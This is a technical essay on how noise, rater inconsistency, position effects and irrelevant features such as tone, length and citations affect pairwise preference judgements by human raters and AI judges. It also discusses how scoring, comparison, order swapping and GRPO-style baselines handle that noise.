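*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) shows that a rater's standard can be unsteady. Fifty people gave continuous feedback while AI agents played three simple games, and nearly identical stretches of play got very different feedback at different moments. This suggests that time between two judgements can add error even when the rater is the same, although these people were watching games rather than reading text and weren't comparing anything.

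More raters help here because one person's lapses are independent of another's. The effect of a changing standard also averages out if half the raters read A first and half read B first. If everyone reads A first, the changing standard can create a position effect, an advantage from being shown first or second.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, describe two ways in which a careless rater might choose. The rater might pay full attention to a share $\theta$ of the pairs and toss a coin for the rest. If an attentive rater would choose A with probability $p$, this one does so with probability

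$$\theta p + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \theta)$$

Alternatively, the rater might always pay some attention but see only a fraction $\theta$ of every quality gap. With $\theta = 0.8$, the two are hard to tell apart when the responses are close and easy to tell apart when they aren't:

| Lead in quality | Attentive rater | Tosses a coin for 20% of pairs | Sees 80% of every gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 73% | 68% | 69% |
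| 5 points | 99% | 89% | 98% |

A rater who picks at random on some pairs will get some obvious ones wrong, however large the lead. This violates the Bradley-Terry assumption that errors follow one logistic curve, since such errors would almost disappear on obvious pairs. If every rater behaved this way, the fitted model would estimate the five-point lead as about 2.1 points.

Obvious pairs are therefore a good way to find inattentive raters. Liu and colleagues call them golden questions and argue that they should have a clear answer and look like the other pairs. They selected the pairs about which a reward model was most certain. On most of six datasets, the model's choices for the most certain tenth of pairs matched the human labels more than 90% of the time. Among 90 paid annotators, those who answered every golden question correctly also did better on the other pairs, and the difference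 was larger than with the usual attention check, an instruction such as "Please select the first option". But a reward model biased towards long answers could pick golden questions that favour annotators with the same bias, so it makes sense for experts to check the questions first, as Liu and colleagues suggest.

When raters earn a bonus for passing, adding more golden questions helps less than one might expect. A longer test measures care more accurately, so raters can ease off until they are just above the pass mark. Liu and colleagues proved that, with the best bonus scheme, the variance in who gets the bonus falls roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$, where $n$ is the number of golden questions. Going from 100 questions to 400 cuts the variance by a little more than half.

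### How clearly a rater sees the difference

Rater consistency, or how strongly a rater's choices follow real differences in quality, acts as a multiplier. Suppose that rater $r$'s impression of response $i$ is $\gamma_r(q_i + d_p + \ell_r)$, where $\gamma_r$ is the rater's consistency. In the Bradley-Terry formula this gives

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma_r[(q_A + d_p + \ell_r) - (q_B + d_p + \ell_r)]}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma_r(q_A - q_B)}}$$

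The prompt effect and the rater's leniency cancel, but the rater's consistency still affects the comparison. A rater with a consistency of 0.5 chooses as if the random errors were twice as wide, which violates the assumption that the errors have the same width for every rater.

A rater's consistency can also depend on the prompt. For example, if it is 2 for packing lists and 0.2 for mathematical proofs, and the two responses in each pair are one point apart in quality, the rater picks the better list 88% of the time and the better proof 55% of the time.

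Sun and colleagues calculated how often raters choose correctly between two responses that the same language model writes to one prompt, assuming the responses' quality follows a bell curve. The share of correct choices depends only on the rater's consistency multiplied by the standard deviation of quality. When this product is 1, raters choose correctly about 67% of the time, and when it is 2, about 78%. A developer can therefore improve accuracy as much by doubling the spread in quality as by doubling the rater's consistency.

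More raters can make up for low consistency when the only question is which response is better, since even an inconsistent rater picks the better one more than half the time. With a one-point gap, a single rater with a consistency of 3 is right 95% of the time. A majority vote needs about 45 independent raters with a consistency of 0.5 to be right as often.

The ranking of responses can be wrong when different raters judge different pairs and the developer treats all raters as equally consistent. Suppose responses A, B and C to one prompt have qualities of 1, 2 and 0. A rater with a consistency of 3 compares A with C, and A wins 95% of the time. A rater with a consistency of 0.5 compares B with C, and B wins 73% of the time. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model estimates that A leads C by three points and B leads C by one, so it ranks A above B. Neither rater favoured the worse response, and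 more choices from each rater on the same pair would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. If both raters had compared both pairs equally often, B would have ranked above A, though the two estimated leads would still be wrong.

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, estimate each judge's consistency along with the quality of the models being compared. In one group of eight AI judges, the consistency estimates ran from 0.046 to 3.511. When two models are one point apart on the quality scale, the least consistent of these judges would pick the better one 51% of the time, and the most consistent 97%. In simulations, the ordinary statistical model's error margins missed the true values more often as the data grew, while their model's margins remained accurate.

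On real data, Xu and colleagues ranked chatbots using AI judges and compared the result with a ranking from human votes. Allowing for consistency raised the correlation between the two rankings from 0.970 to 0.996. They also report a larger gain, from 0.83 to 0.92, in a test with six weak judges and two strong ones, but the reference ranking in that test came from their own method, which gives that method an advantage.

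The choices reveal only relative consistency, because the quality scale has no natural unit. In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) use a similar model with several AI judges, but fit it to the judges' stated probabilities instead of plain choices. Judges with lower estimated consistency also contradicted themselves more, for instance by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Qian and colleagues also tried estimating each judge's consistency separately for each criterion, such as coherence, and found that one estimate per judge was often enough. Xu and colleagues leave open how much consistency varies between tasks.

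Giving more weight to consistent judges reduces random error, but it can strengthen a bias that the judges share. Xu and colleagues point out that their estimate measures how closely a judge's choices follow the fitted ranking, which may be wrong. If most of a panel prefers long answers, the judge that most reliably picks the longer response may get the most weight.

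## What errors come from showing two responses together?

Some errors arise only when a rater sees two responses side by side. A taste for warm advice or long answers, by contrast, can affect a score even when the rater sees only one response. The argument for cancellation relies on a choice being the difference between two separate impressions. But a rater who sees both responses may never form separate impressions, because response B can change what the rater notices about response A. The order of the responses can also affect the choice, since one has to come first.

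### How a second option changes a judgement

In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 116 students how much they would pay for used music dictionaries. Some students saw two dictionaries, and others saw only one.

| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Condition | Like new | Torn cover, otherwise like new |

Students who saw both offered more for B than for A. Among those who saw only one, the average offer was about 24 dollars for A and 20 for B. That difference could be due to chance, but the reversal between the two conditions was highly significant.

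Hsee's explanation is that few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, while everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. Students who see only one dictionary therefore judge it mainly by its cover. Similarly, a rater may think that a response lists all the side effects of a drug until they see a second response that lists three more.

Seeing two responses together changes how much weight a rater gives each feature. Suppose response A is 2 points more accurate than B, but B sounds 3 points more confident. A rater who scores them separately might count accuracy in full and confidence at half, which puts A ahead by 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 points. If the difference in confidence stands out more side by side, and the rater counts it in full, B wins by a point. Subtracting the separate scores would have given the right answer, so the error comes from the side-by-side comparison.

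A comparison corrects a judgement when it gives more weight to a feature that matters, as it did with the number of entries in the dictionaries, which matters to anyone who wants to look things up. It misleads when it gives more weight to a feature that matters less, such as the tone of voice in the two responses.

Separate evaluation is sometimes plainly wrong. Hsee (1998) found that people who each saw only one set of dinnerware valued a set of 24 intact pieces more than a larger set containing the same 24, some extra intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets preferred the larger one. But reversals like these don't settle whether either way of evaluating is reliable in general, as Sunstein (2018) points out in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*.

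Thurstone described a contrast effect, in which a fine specimen makes its neighbour look worse. This is less of a problem when raters only choose the better response. If the effect widens every difference in the same proportion, the better response still wins. But it may lead raters to exaggerate how much better that response is.

### Experiments with distracting features

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested how easily irrelevant features sway AI judges in pairwise comparison and in absolute scoring. The judges were two small and two large open-weight models (which anyone can download) from the Llama and Qwen families. They gave absolute scores from 1 to 7. For comparisons, they saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers combined the results.

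In one experiment, the judges first chose between ordinary responses from MT-Bench, a public set of questions and model answers. Another model then rewrote each rejected response to make it more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and was told not to change the facts. The judges switched to the rewritten response in about 35% of cases when they compared the two responses, and in 9% when they scored each one separately. All three changes had about the same effect, and the large judges switched about as often as the small ones.

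A more sensitive method also switches more often when it should, so these figures don't show that comparison is less accurate. Suppose a judge's impressions of two responses are 5.6 and 5.4, which become scores of 6 and 5. Rewriting the second response in a more assertive tone raises the judge's impression of it to 5.7. A judge that compares the responses now switches to the second one, while a judge that scores them gives both a 6. The tie doesn't count as a switch, although the tone affected both judges equally. If the rewrite had instead corrected a real mistake worth 0.3 points, the comparison would have been right to switch, and the scores would not have shown that the second response was now better.

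Coarse scores sometimes hide a bias that shows up in pairwise comparisons. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), a study of AI judges of speech, one judge gave louder versions of recordings the same average score as the originals, but chose the louder version in 59% of comparisons.

Tripathi and colleagues also tested judges on 400 prompts, each with a question and three format rules that a program could check, such as the number of paragraphs. They told the judges to consider only the rules, so two responses that followed all three should have tied. The judges declared a tie in 2% to 7% of these comparisons, but when they scored each response separately, they gave equal scores in 85% to 93% of cases.

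Ties alone prove little, since a judge that gave every response a 5 would always produce ties. A more informative test paired a response that followed all the rules with one that broke some of them. With ordinary wording, judges usually identified the better response by either method. When the worse response was worded assertively, the two large judges became much less accurate at comparing, especially if that response broke only one or two rules, but their accuracy at scoring barely changed. This is stronger evidence against comparison than the 35% and 9% figures, because here the scores were accurate as well as stable.

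### Which method is more accurate?

Tripathi and colleagues added irrelevant differences between the responses, which a comparison makes more noticeable. Comparison works better when the responses differ mainly in what the judge is supposed to assess.

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, tested AI judges on misleading and ordinary pairs. In the 319 misleading pairs, the worse response looked good but didn't do what the prompt asked. The ordinary pairs came from MT-Bench, with human preferences as the right answers. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs both ways. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tests whether judges can tell when a response uses information about the user appropriately. Each of its 403 pairs contains a suitable response and a flawed one. In the last two rows of the table, a tie counts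 as half right.

| Pairs | Judge | Right with scores | Right with comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading (Jeong and colleagues) | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 36% |
| Misleading | GPT-4o mini | 78% | 68% |
| Misleading | GPT-4o | 88% | 86% |
| Ordinary (Jeong and colleagues) | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 61% |
| Ordinary | GPT-4o mini | 62% | 67% |
| Ordinary | GPT-4o | 52% | 69% |
| Chatbot responses (Landesberg) | GPT-5 | 61% | 81% |
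| Use of personal information (*PersEvalBench*) | Five judges | 81% | 89% |

On the misleading pairs, comparison made GPT-3.5 Turbo less accurate than chance but lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by only two points. The contrast with the ordinary pairs is probably exaggerated, though, because Jeong and colleagues calculated the scores differently. They used the plain scores for the ordinary pairs, but for the misleading pairs they averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each, which produces few ties.

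Ties explain much of GPT-5's result too. It could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. Its scores tied on 60% of pairs, while its comparisons tied on 4%. On 3,662 of the pairs with tied scores, the reference labels favoured one response, and GPT-5 chose correctly 78.5% of the time when it compared them, so it could detect many differences that its scores didn't record. But the advantage of comparison depends on the task. When Landesberg had judges pick the best of four responses, comparing every pair did worse than scoring after accounting for cost.

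In *PersEvalBench*, the right response scored higher in 63% of pairs, tied in 36% and scored lower in about 1%, while comparisons were wrong 11% of the time. A developer who can discard tied pairs might therefore prefer scores, but one who needs a winner for every pair would do better with comparisons.

Irrelevant features still influence newer judges. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, added source labels and other signs of citation to answers without changing their content. In one set of 200 pairs, each containing an original answer and its altered version, GPT-5.5 chose the version with citations 86% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 51% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47%, although they could have declared a tie. Because the judges didn't also score the answers separately, this doesn't show whether comparison made the bias worse.

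A judge can also notice a fault and still choose wrongly. Jeong and colleagues read the explanations for 100 wrong choices and found that 64 correctly described what was wrong with the worse response. When they had judges assess each response separately before comparing the two, GPT-4o mini's accuracy on the misleading pairs rose from 68% to 78%, as high as when it gave scores. Its accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 67% to 64%.

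### Forced choices and ties

A rater who has to choose will pick a winner even when two responses are equally good. If the rater picks at random, this adds noise but favours neither response in the long run. The error is more damaging when an irrelevant feature decides every close case. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o mini always chose the more elaborate of two answers with equal content. Even a very slight preference for elaboration can produce this result if the answers are otherwise equal and the judge makes no random errors, but a Bradley-Terry model fitted to these choices would estimate an enormous difference in quality.

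Repeated comparisons can consistently favor one response even when the two score almost equally. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of good responses, 50 times each. The two responses in a pair scored 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 on average, yet about 86% of the repeated choices agreed with the majority verdict. Some of these preferences may be real, since scores near the top of the scale leave little room to record a difference.

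Offering a tie isn't enough, because the judges in Tripathi and colleagues' experiments and GPT-5 in Landesberg's all had that option and rarely took it. Zhao and colleagues told judges, with increasing firmness, to ignore citations. The strictest instructions, which pushed the judges towards ties, stopped worse responses from winning through citations but also stopped better responses from winning. On 100 pairs where the response without citations had the more complete reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from choosing it every time to 11% of the time, and GPT-5.5 fell to 2%. Two people had independently agreed that the response without citations was better in 91 of those pairs, so most of the ties were mistakes.

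All three judges regained at least 97% accuracy when they first rewrote both responses without citations and then compared the rewrites. This cost more than five times as much as a single comparison.

### How large are position effects?

To include a position effect in the Bradley-Terry model, add a term $\kappa$, an extension that *DIAL* (2026) traces to Davidson and Beaver in 1977:

$$P(\text{A wins when first}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\Delta + \kappa)}} \qquad P(\text{A wins when second}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\Delta - \kappa)}}$$

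As before, $\Delta$ is the quality of A minus the quality of B. A positive $\kappa$ favours the first response and a negative $\kappa$ the second.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues estimated $\kappa$ for 15 AI judges, with values from −2.40 to +1.74. Claude Sonnet 4.6, at +1.42, would choose the first of two equally good responses about 80% of the time. An older DeepSeek chat model, at −2.40, would choose the second 92% of the time.

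*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges for position bias on MT-Bench. Each judge's favoured position won between 50.2% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 69.2% (Qwen 3 8B) of comparisons. Reversing the order changed the verdict on 9% of pairs for the median judge, and on 17% in a harder test with objectively correct answers. Qwen 3 8B had the largest position effect but agreed with itself almost perfectly when it saw the same pairs again, so asking the same question again won't reveal the problem.

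The effect can also depend heavily on the material and the instructions. *BayesJudge* (2026) estimates $\kappa$ for Claude Haiku 4.5 at −2.35 on summaries of news articles, a strong preference for the second response. Xu, Zeng and colleagues estimate it at +0.05 for the same model on short factual answers. So a developer can't rely on a published figure for a judge. These measurements are all of AI judges, and people may behave differently.

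Position matters most when the responses are close in quality, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). This follows from the formula even if $\kappa$ is constant. With $\kappa = 1$, going first raises a response's chance of winning from 50% to 73% against an equal rival, but only from 98% to 99% against a rival four points worse.

### What swapping the order fixes

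The usual remedy is to have the judge compare each pair in both orders. The log-odds that A wins are $\Delta + \kappa$ when A is first and $\Delta - \kappa$ when A is second, so their average is $\Delta$.

Developers often average the win rates instead, or keep only the pairs where the judge picks the same response both times. Averaging the win rates shrinks A's lead but never reverses it. Keeping only the consistent pairs removes $\kappa$ completely if the judge's random errors in the two orders are independent, because

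$$\frac{P(\text{A wins both})}{P(\text{B wins both})} = e^{\Delta + \kappa} \times e^{\Delta - \kappa} = e^{2\Delta}$$

The price is that a strong position effect leaves few consistent pairs. The table assumes that A is one point better than B.

| $\kappa$ | A wins when first | A wins when second | Average | Same response wins both times | A's share of those |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 61% | 88% |
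| 1 | 88% | 50% | 69% | 50% | 88% |
| 2 | 95% | 27% | 61% | 29% | 88% |
| 4 | 99% | 5% | 52% | 5% | 88% |

Swapping works even if $\kappa$ differs from pair to pair, as long as going first helps both responses in a pair equally. Suppose instead that going first adds 1.5 points for A, which has a striking start, and 0.5 points for B, which builds up slowly. The log odds are then $\Delta + 1.5$ with A first and $\Delta - 0.5$ with B first. Their average is $\Delta + 0.5$, so A keeps a half-point advantage from position, which we can't distinguish from quality using the choices alone.

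There is some evidence that the advantage varies between models. Anand compared 12 language models with a fixed rival and found that a model won 8.6 percentage points more often, on average, when its response came first. The advantage had a standard deviation of 7.3 points across models and reached 25 points for one. Part of that variation could be chance, because the models answered only 24 questions. Even a constant $\kappa$ would produce some variation, because it would shift win rates more in close contests than in one-sided ones. In Anand's audit of published model comparisons, only 16% of papers controlled for order.

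Swapping also doesn't correct for a judge's preference for a feature that a response has in both positions. Tripathi and colleagues had already combined both orders when they found that 35% of choices switched. Xu, Zeng and colleagues proved that $\kappa$ can be determined from choices, because the same response appears in both positions, but that a response's quality can't be separated from a judge's preference for a feature the response always has. They also had five judges that preferred elaborate answers look for the best five answers in sets of 30. With voting across both orders, the judges found 61% of the best answers, the same as before. With a correction for length, they found 85%.

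## Can subtracting scores remove the same noise?

Subtracting scores cancels all the noise that a direct choice does. The original derivation of the cancellation subtracted one rater's score for response B from the same rater's score for response A, which removes both the rater's leniency and the prompt effect.

Subtracting scores also keeps the size of the gap between two responses. Scores of 9 and 4 differ by five points and scores of 7 and 6 by one, but a choice records only which response the rater preferred. So canceling shared noise is not by itself a reason to ask raters for choices instead of scores.

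A choice leaves out the size of the score difference. To measure how much information that loses, suppose a choice were the sign of the score difference, with the same bell-curve noise. The table shows how many choices it would then take to estimate the gap as accurately as one score difference does. The figures assume a large number of judgements and a developer who knows how noisy they are.

| True gap, in standard deviations of the noise | Choices needed per score difference |
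|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 |
| 0.71 (the single rater in the worked example) | 1.9 |
| 2 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 69 |

When response A wins nearly every time, one more win adds very little information about how far ahead it is. Scores show the size of the gap more directly, but raters lose some of that detail by rounding, as GPT-5 did when it gave both responses equal scores in 60% of Landesberg's pairs. Where rounding isn't a problem, choices are worth collecting only if they are cheaper than scores or less noisy.

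### Seven tasks, scored and compared

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested whether people's choices are less noisy than their scores. They ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, with 100 people for each task. They randomly assigned each person either to give a number for every item or to see the items in pairs and pick the one with the higher number. To compare the two groups, they turned the scores into choices by comparing each person's answers to consecutive questions, and counted a tie as half an error.

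In the 2014 results, choices had less error in all seven tasks. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) reports different figures for the same tasks, and the journal version, *Topology-dependent Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2016), repeats them.

| Task | 2014: error with choices / scores | Revised: error with choices / scores | Revised: median time with choices / scores |
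|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% / 18% | 6% / 17% | 98 s / 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% / 17% | 13% / 17% | 31 s / 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% / 46% | 17% / 20% | 84 s / 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% / 46% | 40% / 42% | 316 s / 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% / 31% | 20% / 29% | 66 s / 134 s |
| Advertising taglines | 29% / 31% | 44% / 42% | 251 s / 342 s |
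| Relevance of search results | 22% / 27% | 31% / 35% | 105 s / 185 s |

After the revision, choices do better in six of the seven tasks, and their average advantage falls from about 10 percentage points to about 4. Their advantage for distances, the most striking result, falls from 29 points to 3.

The advantage that remains must come from lower unshared noise, because leniency can't explain it. Shah and colleagues compared only numbers from the same person, so any constant leniency had already cancelled. Someone who overestimates every distance by 200 miles still puts the distances in the right order, and so does someone who doubles them all.

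They suggest that people choose without working out two numbers and comparing them. A person can easily see which of two circles on a screen is bigger without knowing what fraction of the box either fills. Rounding probably also contributes, since guessing 35 for both photographs counts as half an error even if one face looks slightly older.

The tasks closest to rating a chatbot's responses are judging taglines for one product and image results for one search. In the revised figures, choices had an error rate two points higher for taglines and four points lower for search results. Neither task has right answers, so "error" here means how often people disagreed with each other, and a bias they all shared would lower it.

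Across the tasks, making choices took between 44% and 73% as long as giving scores. But these times are for the whole task, and people who see the items in pairs may have fewer answers to give, so each answer wasn't necessarily faster.

### When is one bit enough?

Shah and colleagues also worked out when the lower noise of choices makes up for the missing size. Suppose a developer has $d$ items to evaluate and can afford $n$ judgements. Scores have independent errors with variance $\sigma_c^2$, and comparisons have errors with variance $\sigma_o^2$. The developer either scores every item equally often or compares every pair equally often. For large $n$, the average squared error per item, in the worst case and with the best method of estimation, is

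$$\text{scores: } \frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{comparisons: at most } \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\cdot\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n}$$

Here $\kappa$ is the better item's chance of winning multiplied by its chance of losing, for the most unequal pair that the developer thinks possible. (It has nothing to do with the position effect, which had the same symbol.) Comparing is therefore sure to be better if

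$$\frac{5\,\sigma_o^2}{\kappa^2} < \sigma_c^2$$

The factor $d/n$ appears in both errors and cancels. The choice between scoring and comparing therefore depends on the noise and the range of quality, not on the number of items or judgements. Asking for a yes-or-no answer reduces accuracy by the same factor whatever the size of the project.

The guarantee is too conservative to be very useful. Since $\kappa$ can't exceed 1/4, scores must have at least 80 times the error variance of comparisons before the theorem applies. If the better item in the most unequal pair wins 98% of the time, the factor is about 10,000. Shah and colleagues also proved a condition under which scoring is sure to be better, but the two results leave a huge range between them undecided, which probably includes most real raters. Lee and Courtade's *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons* later improved the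 lower bounds on the error of comparisons, which narrows the range from one side.

The first row of the earlier table gives a more practical threshold for two responses of nearly equal quality. Choices are more informative than score differences if the standard deviation of their noise is below about 80% of the standard deviation of the noise in the score difference. A developer should measure the score noise after subtraction. Otherwise, when the scores come from a mixture of raters, $\sigma_c^2$ includes differences in leniency that subtraction would have removed, which makes the scores look worse than they need to.

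Shah and colleagues tried the full estimation on three tasks, using five people's answers at a time. Choices ordered the items better than scores did in all three tasks. Choices also gave a smaller squared error for distances and piano notes, but not for spelling mistakes, where the two methods had nearly equal errors.

The result for distances is suspicious. The averaged scores had a Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two orderings agree, of only 0.085, which corresponds to about 46% of pairs in the wrong order. Yet in the revised table, individuals were wrong only 20% of the time. A few wild guesses may have dominated the averages. But the error rate for individuals in the original table was also 46%, and Shah and colleagues left the tau unchanged when they revised the table.

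### Adjusting for each rater

If different raters scored the two responses, a developer can try to estimate how lenient each rater is and correct for it.

The simplest correction is centring, or subtracting a rater's average score from each of that rater's scores. This removes leniency but adds error, because the average also depends on which responses the rater saw. In Sunkavalli's audit of AI judges, leniency had a variance of 4,048 and everything else in a score had a variance of 20,145. Subtracting a judge's average over $m$ other essays, chosen at random, therefore removes 4,048 and adds about $20{,}145/m$. With four essays, it adds about 5,000, which is more than it removes. With 100, it adds only about 200, so the net reduction is 95% of the variance due to leniency.

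Centring goes wrong if raters don't get similar work. Suppose one rater sees only responses from a weak model and another sees only responses from a strong one. Their averages differ because the responses differ, and centring would make the two models look equally good. Assigning responses to raters at random prevents this. If the assignment isn't random, the raters' work has to overlap.

Suppose two groups of raters have no responses in common. If we add five points to the leniency of everyone in the first group and subtract five points from the quality of every response they scored, every predicted score stays the same, so no amount of data can show which version is right. Raters need to be linked by shared responses, either directly or through a chain of other raters. Shah and colleagues similarly require a chain of comparisons to connect every item to every other.

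One shared response is enough in principle to estimate the difference in two judges' leniency, but in practice the estimate is too noisy. If two of Sunkavalli's judges scored one essay in common, the estimated difference would have an error variance of 11,186. The true differences in leniency have a variance of only 8,096, so it would be better not to correct the scores. Ten shared essays on different prompts would reduce the error variance to about 1,100.

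Some raters also spread their scores more widely than others, so a fuller model gives each rater a slope as well as an offset. Estimating both requires shared responses that differ in quality, because if they are all equally good, a rater's high scores could come from leniency or from a steep slope.

Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, combined scores, comparisons and rater adjustment. Eight clinicians rated five possible answers to each of 57 questions about psychiatric practice, from 0 to 100. They overlapped heavily, with an average of 11.5 sets of ratings per question. The researchers turned each clinician's ratings into choices, dropped the ties, and fitted a Bradley-Terry model with an offset $\omega_r$ and a slope $\gamma_r$ for each clinician:

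$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[\omega_r + \gamma_r(q_A - q_B)]}}$$

The slope corresponds to consistency in the Bradley-Terry model with unequal raters. The offset favours whichever answer the formula lists first, as a position effect does. If that order is arbitrary, the offset should be zero, because otherwise the chances of A beating B and B beating A don't add up to 1. The offset doesn't represent leniency, which had already cancelled when the researchers compared ratings from the same clinician.

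Lamparth and colleagues think that most of the differences between their clinicians are legitimate, because some experts accept a wider range of answers than others. If a rater's severity reflects a real professional standard, any adjustment that removes it also throws away information.

### Subtracting the group's average

Developers also subtract scores in the last step of training. The reward for each response comes from the reward model or, for math problems, from a program that checks the answer. In the simplest method, the algorithm changes the probability of each response in proportion to its reward. If a reward model gives two recipes scores of 7 and 8, the algorithm raises the probability of both, and it takes many samples before the better one gains more probability than the other.

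The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline from each reward. The result, called the advantage, is positive for responses that do better than expected and negative for the others. A baseline that doesn't depend on the response leaves the average update unchanged. If $\pi(i)$ is the probability of response $i$ and $\nabla$ is the direction in which the algorithm would change the model to increase a quantity, the baseline contributes, on average,

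$$b \sum_i \pi(i)\, \nabla \log \pi(i) = b\, \nabla \sum_i \pi(i) = 0$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1.

Leave-one-out methods use the other responses to the same prompt as the baseline. With $n$ responses, the advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

Subtracting the baseline cancels the prompt effect and any arbitrary constant that a reward model may add to every response to a prompt. Lambert explains that leaving out the response's own reward keeps the baseline independent of that response. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) subtracts the average of the whole group, including the response itself. Compared with leaving it out, this multiplies every advantage by $(n-1)/n$, which changes the size of the update but not its direction. GRPO then usually divides by the group's standard deviation, which is more controversial.

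The baseline has some noise of its own. If rewards for responses to one prompt have a variance of $\sigma^2$, the average of the other $n-1$ has a variance of $\sigma^2/(n-1)$, as Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) note in *Shrinking the Variance*. The advantage therefore has a variance of

$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{n-1}\right)$$

Subtracting the average score of the other responses doubles the unshared variance when there are two responses, as in any comparison of a pair. With four responses the variance is multiplied by 1.33, with eight by 1.14, and with sixteen by 1.07. Green and Stokey's large contests work for the same reason, since the luck of many opponents averages out.

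Extra responses take computing time, so some methods calculate the baseline from the whole batch of prompts instead. *BASIS* (2026) describes one such method, REINFORCE++, which needs only one response per prompt but may have a poor baseline for any particular prompt. For example, almost any answer to an easy question in a hard batch gets a positive advantage.

Zeng and colleagues mix the two baselines. If average rewards vary between prompts with a variance of $s$, and $v$ is the error variance of the leave-one-out average, the best weight on the batch average is close to $v/(v+s)$ in a large batch. Suppose rewards are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model's success rates on different prompts have an average of 50% and a variance of 0.10. The variance within a prompt is then 0.15 on average, and the baselines have these errors:

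| Responses per prompt | Error variance: same prompt | Error variance: whole batch | Error variance: best mix | Weight on the batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 60% |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.033 | 33% |
| 16 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.009 | 9% |

With two responses per prompt, the batch average is the better of the two baselines, even though it ignores the prompt. In the employer's problem, too, subtracting part of an opponent's output worked better than subtracting all of it. A training baseline can be this kind of compromise because it doesn't change the average update.

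In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, the mixed baseline reduced the variance of the updates by 11% to 67% compared with leave-one-out. The trained models improved less. A small model trained on school mathematics problems scored 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points higher with the mixed baseline than with the next best baseline. With a reward model trained on human preferences, another model's win rate on a general test rose from 55.3% to 56.7%.

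### Dividing by the spread

Subtraction removes an offset, and dividing by the group's standard deviation removes a difference in scale. If a reward model spreads its scores twice as widely for one prompt as for another, the division gives both the same spread. But it also enlarges differences that are small because the responses are alike. Two responses with rewards of 7.01 and 7.00 might differ only by noise, but after the division they are as far apart as a pair with rewards of 9 and 5.

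Right-or-wrong rewards always have the same scale, so dividing them by their standard deviation mainly changes how much each prompt matters. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the standard deviation in a large group is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is small when nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. A prompt with a 1% or 99% success rate therefore gets about five times as much weight, relative to its effect on the success rate, as a prompt with a 50% success rate. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the division makes the algorithm maximise an arcsine function of the success rate, while Dr. GRPO, a variant without the division, maximises the success rate itself.

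Zeng and colleagues leave out the division, citing evidence that it distorts the objective without improving results. But *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that leaving it out makes the advantages smaller. In a group of eight responses with one right answer, they shrink by a factor of nearly three. A developer can make up for some of this with larger updates, but no single increase fits every prompt, because the factor is only two when half the answers are right.

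The extra weight on hard prompts may be useful, but the same weight on prompts the model has nearly mastered is harder to justify. A developer who wants to emphasise hard prompts could give them more weight directly.

### Groups of two

With only two responses, GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives the better one an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, however far apart their rewards were. This keeps only which response won and discards the size of the gap, which was the main benefit of using scores.

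Nothing is lost when rewards are simply right or wrong, because the gap between the two scores is always one or zero. *It Takes Two* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) shows that using pairs also removes the distortion caused by the division. A right answer gets +1 only if its partner is wrong, which happens with probability $1-p$, so its average advantage is $1-p$. A wrong answer gets −1 only if its partner is right, so its average advantage is $-p$. Subtracting the true success rate $p$ from each reward, without dividing, would give the same advantages.

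Wu and colleagues report that groups of two kept 98.1% of the performance of groups of sixteen, with an eighth of the responses and 21% of the training time. They argue that a group is useful mainly for contrasting good and bad responses, and less for providing an accurate average. Two responses by the same model to the same prompt tend to push the model's parameters in similar directions. When the algorithm subtracts one push from the other, the common part cancels. If the pushes have correlation $\rho$, subtracting with the best weighting multiplies the variance by $1-\rho^2$, the same factor as in the employer's partial subtraction.

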